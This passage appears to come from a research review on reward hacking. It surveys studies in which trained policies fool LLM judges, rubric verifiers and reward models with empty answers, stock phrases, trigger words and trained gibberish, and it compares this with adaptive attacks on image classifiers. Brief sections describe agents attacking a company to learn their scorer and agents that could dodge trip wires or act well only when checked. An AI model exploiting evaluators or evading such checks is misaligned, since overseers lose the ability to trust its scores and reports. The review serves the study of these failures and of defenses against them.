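The evidence that fine-tuning caused the collapse is mixed. Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers on the verifiers. Empty symbols fooled the original model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, while gibberish fooled the original 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6%. The original model therefore already had both weaknesses that the policy later exploited in the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original model. Chance may also have mattered, since the policy trained against the original model may never have produced such an answer.

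The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original problem, while the standard prompt for general models contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense. Another fine-tuned verifier, general-verifier, was also given the problem and was also vulnerable to several kinds of bad answer. Yet on one dataset, training with it produced a better policy than training with rules alone, averaging 60.6% across benchmarks compared with 58.7%.

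xVerify did well on every test. The bad answers that Huang and colleagues highlight fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and its average reward during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They think it was harder to manipulate because it wrote no reasoning that an answer could steer. But it was also larger than the fine-tuned verifier and much more accurate on the fixed dataset, so this comparison can't establish which difference mattered.

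GPT-4o provided the reference scores throughout. On 1,000 answers, it agreed with two human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, GPT-4o had also labeled the fixed dataset and supplied the standard for fine-tuning, so the reference scores, the dataset and the fine-tuning could all share its mistakes. The annotators also checked ordinary answers, not symbols and gibberish. GPT-4o sometimes accepts empty answers itself, so its scores are more likely to understate the exploitation than to overstate it. The fall in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence that the policy got worse.

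### A judge that accepted empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure they came across during ordinary training. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model that compared each response with a correct answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking these responses correct.

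Qwen2.5-72B does well on fixed tests of judging. It was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a human-labeled benchmark, and its agreement with human judgments on another 500 answers had a kappa of 0.88. After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. The last two columns show how often the judges accepted these responses across five datasets.

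| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average acceptance | Highest for any response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Accuracy on VerifyBench was a poor guide to how easily a model could be fooled. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen model was less accurate but much harder to fool.

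The weakness also depended on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a dataset of general reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues found that their bad answers fooled the same model 1.2% of the time on average, and their prompt may be part of the reason. A judge's test result therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt, and may not hold if the developer changes that prompt before training.

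Zhao and colleagues did not track a reference score during the collapsed run, so it is unclear when the policy stopped improving or how much of its earlier ability it lost. The failure itself was clear without one, because the responses contained no answer. The researchers also trained judges that rejected nearly all such responses, but did not report training a policy against those judges.

### Weak and strong verifiers for rubrics

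Open-ended questions have no single correct answer to check against, so developers may use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. One criterion for a medical question might be that the response tells the patient when to seek urgent care. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B,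 agreed on 92.1% of each.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members said the response did not meet.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start of training | Weak verifier, end | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

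With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward leveled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase in wrong credits on medical questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

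In this study, the fixed test correctly predicted which verifier would work better, but it was less useful for predicting how badly the weaker one would do. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria in the fixed test, yet nearly two-thirds of its new credits were wrong by the end of training.

The weak verifier mostly erred by giving credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, and the policy did not discover a strange input like a lone symbol, so it seems to have produced more of the responses that the verifier already tended to overrate.

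A stronger verifier couldn't correct a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether they were true or avoided something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encouraged long answers with more claims, including false ones, but they did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

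Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. Its members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but they may share blind spots with the verifiers. A credit counted as wrong only if all three members rejected the criterion, so the reported shares of wrong credits are conservative. The larger problem is that the panel's verdict depended on whether it had a rubric. It missed the decline in quality when it had the rubric but found it when it didn't. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

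They also tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

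### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some evaluators remain useful when a policy is trained against them, even though they make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. It distinguishes random errors, errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and errors that follow a pattern but give the policy nothing to exploit.

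Random errors mostly slow training down. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, regardless of what the answers look like. The average reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for a right answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one, and the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6. Correct answers still get higher rewards on average, so training moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the formula doesn't predict every outcome.

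The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The study used ordinary training but deliberately added errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems. Because a program could calculate every answer, its reference score is the most trustworthy of any study discussed here. With a correct verifier, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy.

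| Error added to the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts at moderate rates | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Leveled off too early |
| Accepting anything that contained "Certainly" | Leveled off at 64.3% |
| Accepting anything that contained "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

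GRPO compares answers within a group, which explains the early leveling off. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, so an ordinary answer gets an average reward of 0.6. An answer with the accepted word always gets a reward of 1, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, all the rewards are 1, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from and accuracy stops improving.

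The word "python" did more damage than "Certainly" because it changed how the policy solved problems. The policy began to write computer code and make up the result of running it. These answers were usually wrong but always earned the reward, so training replaced a working method with this one. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and mostly still worked through the problem correctly.

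The verifier's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even if the verifier at first accepted very few wrong answers. In another test, accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses on one side of the right answer, but only leveled off early when it accepted them on both sides, even though the second verifier made more errors. Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome better with a measure that combined how often answers with the trigger appeared at first and how much advantage they received. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the policy to learn it.

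Gupta and Joshi classify the judge in Zhao and colleagues' study as exploitable, and report that one stock phrase came to make up 94.26% of the policy's outputs. They contrast it with a study of programming tasks in which incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps. A fixed audit had predicted which tests would reward wrong programs. Errors that a policy can't exploit may still do harm. When researchers replaced correct answers in the training data with a model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

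The classification is useful but partly circular. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and this may become clear only after training. Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. The weaknesses in Huang and colleagues' original verifier were not exploited in their experiments, but a different policy might have found them. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

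### Training a policy to attack a reward model

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used an attack called TOMPA to train policies to find meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

1. The policy writes a response, which the computer stores as a list of token numbers.
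2. A fixed mapping changes which piece of text each number stands for, so a sensible response usually turns into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the changed text.
4. GRPO updates the policy using the scores.

Zhang and colleagues used two mappings. One decoded the numbers with the vocabulary of a different model, and the other shuffled a single vocabulary at random. The policy received only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients. They then tested each trained policy on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each.

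| Text scored | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Trained gibberish, different vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gave random tokens a low score, so it did not simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Shuffling the vocabulary was not enough to get a high score either, since responses with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 before training. The reward model would have passed a check with random gibberish, but a policy with feedback found gibberish that scored far above good answers. Both mappings also worked against a second reward model, built on Qwen.

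In at least one of the attacks, the score depended on the length of the response. With the different-vocabulary mapping, shortened responses scored below GPT-5's average even at 1,792 tokens, but the full 2,048-token responses averaged above 30. A test that used only the shortened responses would have missed the problem.

The study had no independent reference score. The reward model under attack also scored GPT-5's answers, so those scores allow a comparison but don't measure quality. The conclusion therefore depends on the trained text being obvious gibberish. Zhang and colleagues report no systematic human ratings, but their published examples consist of repeated fragments of code and text in several languages, and it's hard to see how anyone could consider them better than a coherent answer.

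The mapping is the main difference from ordinary training, in which the evaluator scores the text that the policy wrote. A fluent model would almost never write these gibberish strings itself. With the mapping, the policy could start from fluent sentences and still send the reward model gibberish from the first step. Zhang and colleagues also did not penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. Such a penalty could have made the attack harder, but Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their runs, and Huang and colleagues trained without one too.

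Huang and colleagues' policy learned to produce meaningless text without any mapping, but it was trained against a much smaller verifier that was already easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the same reward model without the mapping, which would help show whether ordinary training can reach the errors they found.

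## How far does a learning policy resemble an adaptive attacker?

A policy in training searches for high scores much as an adaptive attacker does, though it usually knows less about the evaluator and is more limited in the outputs it can try. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which predates most experiments on reward models, described a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The system gains from any flaw in the reward, whether or not the designer would approve of the result. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning. The reward function usually stays fixed while the system learns.

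*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the idea to any "helper" system used to train or check a main system. It rates the risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. For a policy trained on a learned reward model, it rates the ability as medium and the incentive as high, because exploiting the helper is "part of the training objective" when training maximizes the helper's score. For a policy trained to imitate human examples, the ability is the same but the incentive is low, because training only rewards matching the examples. These ratings are the essay's judgments, not measurements, but the difference in incentive follows from how the two kinds of training work.

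The argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluator overrates some outputs.
2. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not they deserve their scores.
3. The policy sometimes writes overrated outputs, or outputs that lead toward them, so training can reinforce them.
4. Nobody corrects the evaluator before the policy has learned to exploit it.

If all four hold, the policy will come to produce outputs that the evaluator overrates.

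### Evaluators with errors to exploit

Evaluators almost certainly overrate some outputs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained on human feedback frequently exploit errors in their learned rewards, producing text that the reward model scores very highly but human raters score badly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They call a score unhackable if a change of policy that raises the average score can never lower the average true value. An exact copy of the true value obviously qualifies. Apart from such copies, they proved that if the policy may choose any probabilities for its outputs, a score can be unhackable only if either the score or the true value is constant. Even an evaluator that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test:

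| Answer | True value | Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% | 90% |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |

Policy A has an average score and average true value of 0.50. Switching to policy B raises the score to 0.81 but lowers the true value to 0.45, because the evaluator scores the fair answer too high. The policy with the highest possible score in this example always gives the good answer, and it also has the highest true value. The proof therefore shows that harmful changes almost always exist, but it doesn't show that training will make them.

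### Learning without the evaluator's gradients

Many of the broken image defenses had looked strong because they hid their gradients. An evaluator might do the same, for example by rounding its scores or writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This would hinder an attacker using projected gradient descent, but it wouldn't protect against a policy, because the policy's training never uses the evaluator's gradient.

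Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes output $y$, and let $s(y)$ be the evaluator's score for that output. Training tries to raise the average score, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,s(y)$. Changing the policy's weights doesn't change the score of any given output, only how often the policy writes it. So the gradient of the average is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

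The second step uses the fact that the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The result is the policy-gradient formula. The method based on it is known as REINFORCE, among other names, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) credits REINFORCE to a 1992 paper by Williams. The training algorithm samples outputs, gets their scores from the evaluator, and multiplies each score by a gradient that comes entirely from the policy's own network. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that the formula doesn't need the gradient of the scored function, so it works on functions that nobody can look inside. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the function doesn't have to be continuous either.

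Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and an overrated one 10% of the time, and the evaluator scores them 0.6 and 1. If a single weight controls the choice through a logistic function, the gradient of the expected score is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.036$. With a step size of 10, one update raises the probability of the overrated answer from 10% to about 13.7%. The calculation uses no information about the evaluator except the two scores.

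GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the experiments described earlier, also rescales each output's score by subtracting the average score of its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven outputs score 0.6 and an eighth scores 1, the eighth gets a training signal of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38. If the eighth had scored only 0.6004, the signals would be almost the same. Defensive distillation protected networks from some attacks by making their gradients extremely small, but small differences in an evaluator's scores don't necessarily slow GRPO down.

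In a simplified setting, learning from scores even recovers the slope that the evaluator hides. Suppose the policy's output is a number $a$, equal to an adjustable value $m$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[s(a)\,\frac{a-m}{\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[s(a)].$$

If the score has a usable derivative, both sides equal the average of that derivative. Asadulaev and colleagues use this result to connect the two ways of learning. If the evaluator rounds its input, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, but the average score still changes with $m$ because the noise pushes some outputs past the next rounding step. The policy's randomness therefore smooths the score. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately did something similar by averaging gradients over random points. This example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it for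 language models, because they produce text rather than a number with added noise.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues attacked several defenses for image classifiers using the classifiers' output scores but not their gradients. Their attack changes an image slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and compares the two scores. The average of many such comparisons determines how the attack changes the image next.

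| Defense | Data | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the score-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Under 1% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | No substantial fall |

The attack defeated the defenses that had relied on masking their weaknesses from gradient-based or transfer attacks. It made no comparable gain against adversarial training, which had not relied on masking.

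Asadulaev and colleagues explain that learning from scores takes many samples because each score is a single number with no information about which changes would raise it, which makes the estimated gradient noisy. The policy also learns nothing if the evaluator gives the same score to everything the policy writes. An evaluator that gives no partial credit for getting close to an exploit may therefore be hard to exploit, but this is true whether or not its gradients are hidden.

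### The two compared point by point

| | Adaptive attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Make the defense fail | Raise the evaluator's score by any means |
| Knowledge at the start | Often the full design | Usually none |
| Feedback | Scores, and often gradients | Scores only |
| Search budget | From a few queries to a long training run | Can run to millions of scored outputs |
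| Outputs it can try | Anything the threat model allows | Only what the policy has some real chance of writing |
| What lasts | A successful input for each case, or a general method | Habits that raise the score across many prompts |
| Intent | To defeat the defense | None required |
| Changes by the defender | None once the attack begins | Usually none during a run, though developers can retrain the evaluator |

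A learning policy most resembles an adaptive attacker in how it uses feedback. Reinforcement learning follows the same cycle as Nasr and colleagues' attacks, and one of their attackers was trained with GRPO. But their reward measured success at breaking a defense, while an ordinary policy's reward is supposed to measure good work.

A policy can partly make up for its lack of knowledge with many attempts. In the MELON experiment, the search program got most of its success from feedback, before anyone told it how the defense worked. But a policy's feedback is usually only a single number for a long output, while the search program could also read the system's responses.

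### Rewards for good work

Unlike an attacker, a policy can also raise its score by giving better answers. If good answers earn the highest possible score, an exploit can't score higher. The benefit of an exploit therefore depends on how well the policy scores without it.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. GRPO turns a reward of 1 into a training signal of about 0.23 on questions the policy gets right 95% of the time, and a signal of 2 on questions it gets right 20% of the time. Correct answers to the harder questions get the larger signal too, but the policy can't produce them reliably, while an exploit works every time. Being able to get reward through correct answers therefore removes little of the incentive to exploit the verifier on hard questions. It mostly changes which questions reinforce exploits strongly, and it may delay exploits while the policy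 still has easy improvements to make.

A reward model with no upper limit on its scores is worse in this respect, because an exploit may outscore the best honest answer, as the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' attack did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests capping the reward to prevent unlikely strategies with extreme payoffs. A cap makes the best exploits score the same as the best honest work, but it doesn't stop the cleaning robot from getting full marks by closing its eyes, because that score is within the limit.

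### Outputs that the policy can reach

Someone attacking an image classifier can set each pixel directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that a learning agent may not be able to do this. If a reward model evaluates what happens in the agent's environment, the agent has to cause the events that fool it. If a robot's reward model wrongly gives a high reward to a certain pattern of pixels, the robot can earn that reward only by making the pattern appear in front of the camera.

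This restriction is weaker for language models, since the evaluator's input is exactly the text the policy outputs. But the policy still learns only from its own outputs, so in practice it doesn't learn the exploits it is least likely to generate.

A policy may still reach an improbable exploit in stages. Suppose an exploit combines five unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of outputs, so that all five appear together only once in 10 billion outputs. If the evaluator gives extra credit only for the whole combination, the policy will probably never find it. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, training can make the features common one after another until the complete exploit is common too, and the restriction will only have delayed it.

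### Habits that pay across many prompts

An attacker can design a different adversarial example for every image, whereas a policy has one set of weights for all prompts, and each update changes its behavior on many of them. An evaluator's error on a single question therefore contributes very little to training, especially if the behavior that exploits it loses points on other questions.

Training a policy removes many one-off exploits but favors general ones. The lone symbols, stock openings and uses of "python" that policies learned in the training experiments all worked on a wide range of questions. A developer can notice a general exploit more easily than a thousand separate ones, but a single general exploit can ruin nearly all of a policy's outputs, as happened when Huang and colleagues' verifier began to reward meaningless text. A policy can also learn exploits that it uses only on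 certain kinds of prompt, such as medical questions.

### The KL penalty

Attackers seldom face anything like the penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues give the objective behind it:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

As before, $\pi_0$ is the original model, also called the reference model, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence used in Gao and colleagues' experiments. According to the FAR.AI essay, such a penalty is necessary because reward models give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers keep updating them during training.

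The penalty charges more for habits that the original model rarely showed. If a family of outputs had a total probability of $p$ at the start, a policy that always writes something from that family has a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, and so pays at least $\tau \log(1/p)$. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.6, an exploit scores 1, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The policy that best balances score and penalty uses the exploit this often:

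| Original probability of the exploit | Cost of always using it | Share of outputs in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.46 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.92 | 0.003% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.38 | Practically none |

The exploit adds 0.4 to the score, so using it constantly is worthwhile only if the resulting penalty is less than 0.4. A penalty of this strength effectively removes the two rarest exploits but barely affects the most common one. An exploit's probability should be counted across the whole family of outputs, since any meaningless symbol that earns the same score works equally well.

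The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a large enough gain can outweigh it for almost any output. A score between 0 and 1 limits the gain. But Zhang and colleagues' trained gibberish scored about 16 to 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average, so a developer using that reward model would need a much larger $\tau$ for the same effect.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a new behavior is an exploit or a skill. Showing the steps of a proof might be rare in the original model and a real improvement, but making it a habit is penalized exactly as much as adopting an equally rare trick. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only stopped their policies earlier on the same curve. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of penalty can substantially change how the final model behaves.

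*Where does adversarial pressure come from*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone would build a system that considers all possible plans when it could consider only plans similar to past ones. The KL penalty is a mild version of that restriction. It works best against outputs that look nothing like normal text, and does much less to prevent familiar kinds of answers that the evaluator overrates, such as the medical responses in Mahmoud and colleagues' study that met only part of a criterion. The penalty is likely to make the exploits that training finds look more ordinary, which may make them harder to notice.

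### Stopping the policy or changing the evaluator

A developer can stop a learning policy at any time by ending the training run, which isn't possible with a determined attacker. If the developer stops before the policy has learned an exploit, or returns to an earlier version, the exploit does no harm. But someone has to notice the problem, which is hard to do from the evaluator's score because it keeps rising while the exploit spreads. A policy is also unlikely to abandon an exploit by itself, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says of agents that have found an easy way to get high reward.

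The same paper suggests trip wires, weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor. If the policy starts to use one, the designers know it has begun exploiting its reward and can stop it. But a trip wire catches only a policy that happens to find it, and the paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and avoid it.

Stopping also protects less well if the developer then tries again. The FAR.AI essay predicts that companies will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system over one failed check. They are more likely to adjust the training and repeat it, giving the process several chances to produce a system that passes. The check provides no gradient, but the developers' choices still select for systems that do well on it. The essay compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set.

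Developers can also keep retraining the evaluator while the policy learns. This breaks the fourth premise if the corrections arrive in time. But the policy may find exploits faster than people can label them, and the exploits may fool the people too. In the essay's example, a training process learned to make a robot look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Retraining on a known exploit can also leave others open, as it did in Go, where new adversaries beat programs that had learned to defeat the old ones. Unless retraining removes the underlying weakness, the policy may find another exploit.

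### Learning how the evaluator works

Most policies start without a description of their evaluator. The FAR.AI essay distinguishes three kinds of knowledge or access: a general idea of how the evaluation works, the ability to query the evaluator, and full access to its weights and code. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has something close to the second. The essay adds that the "adversary" may be just a fairly stupid optimization process.

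*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes keeping the agent from learning how its reward is computed. This could prevent an agent from working out an exploit by reasoning about the evaluator. It wouldn't stop training from finding one, because the scores carry information about the evaluator's errors, and policy-gradient updates use that information even if no one, including the policy, understands it.

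A capable agent may learn how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how their scorer worked.

Such knowledge would weaken two of the restrictions on a policy. An agent that has found out how its scorer works might write a complicated exploit on its first attempt, without first earning partial credit. The KL penalty for that exploit might also be small, because the penalty compares the policy with the reference model given the same context. If that context describes the scorer's weakness, the reference model may be fairly likely to write the exploit too. A test that treats the evaluator's design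 as secret could then badly underestimate the risk. Researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to defenses for the same reason.

### Three claims about intent

A good objection to calling any of this an attack is that a training algorithm has no intentions, unlike a human attacker, who wants the defense to fail, studies each repair and looks for ways around it. If the evaluator rewarded only good work, the same algorithm would produce good work. On this view, words like "adversary" suggest a hostile mind and distract from the ordinary task of giving the policy a better reward.

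The objection is right about the algorithm, but it runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A policy that intends to deceive the evaluator would need some representation of the evaluator and a plan to mislead it. A policy that learns to answer with a single bracket shows no sign of either. Some advanced agents may form such plans, but high scores for bad outputs are not enough to show an intent to deceive.

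*The policy searches as an attacker does.* This requires only that training uses the evaluator's scores to decide which outputs to make more likely, then tries new outputs based on the result, as all ordinary reinforcement learning does. According to the FAR.AI essay, the optimization process will "try" (quotation marks in the original) to exploit a helper even if the system it produces does not.

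*The policy's outputs depend on the evaluator's errors.* This is the weakest claim, and it can be true without any learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes all its answers before the evaluator scores any of them, so the search is not adaptive. Yet the evaluator is more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring answer than the others. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under this method as well.

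The resemblance to an adaptive attacker depends on the claim about search. If a policy depends on the evaluator's errors, the evaluator's score is already an unreliable guide to quality. Search explains how the policy can reach errors that the original model's outputs would almost never have triggered, and so how it can produce outputs outside what a fixed test covered. Neither the dependence nor the search requires intent. The objection's proposed remedy, a better reward, is compatible with this, since an evaluator with fewer reachable errors leaves less for the search to find.

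Whether a policy intends to deceive would affect the choice of safeguards. A policy without that intent may exploit an evaluator blatantly, because its training doesn't reward hiding the exploit from a reference score it never receives. An agent with that intent could behave well whenever it expected a check, recognize trip wires, or try to mislead the people who supply the reference scores. A separate reference score is therefore much better evidence about a policy with no intent to deceive than about an agent that knows the reference exists.

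## Which defenses have held, and do evaluators have an equivalent?

Three approaches have held up against adaptive attacks better than most. Developers can train a network on attacks computed against it as it learns, prove that no attack within a stated limit will work, or design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Evaluators have a rough equivalent of each, but it lacks some of what made the original work.

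### Adversarial training

Adversarial training survived the 2018 tests in which Athalye and colleagues wholly or partly broke seven other methods. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a problem in two parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with true label $y$, and $S$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds:

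1. Run projected gradient descent against the current network to alter each training image.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. When an image comes up again, discard the old altered version and compute a new one.

On CIFAR-10, their network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Small networks trained for robustness sometimes failed to learn and gave every image the same label.

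The third step matters because training may move the weaknesses that a precomputed attack targets instead of removing them. Suppose a classifier recognizes pandas by texture and shape. Each cue counts 1 in favor of "panda", and an attacker can subtract a total of 1.5, split between the cues in any way. If the classifier puts a weight of $w$ on texture and $1-w$ on shape, its lead for "panda" under the worst attack is $1 - 1.5\max(w, 1-w)$.

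| Weight on texture | Lead under an old attack on texture | Lead under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 1 | −0.5 |

Attacking the first classifier and training on the resulting images produces the third. It does very well on those images, but an attacker can now target shape. Only the classifier with equal weights withstands a new attack, and training produces it only if the attack keeps changing as the classifier does.

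Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on images from the one-step attack with a large limit overfitted to those images and had no robustness against projected gradient descent. They also report that training on images made by attacking other networks leaves a network vulnerable to white-box attacks. Language-model defenses trained on known attacks later failed in much the same way.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

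RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy that other attacks have found. It excludes defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop, since these features often obstruct gradients without adding much robustness. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, its entries in April 2026 included:

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
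|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |

Mądry and colleagues' network now scores less than two points below the figure they first reported, which is unusual for a defense this old. The best entry's developers used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images, but an attacker can still change the network's answer on about a fifth of all test images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the best robust accuracy was only 42.66%.

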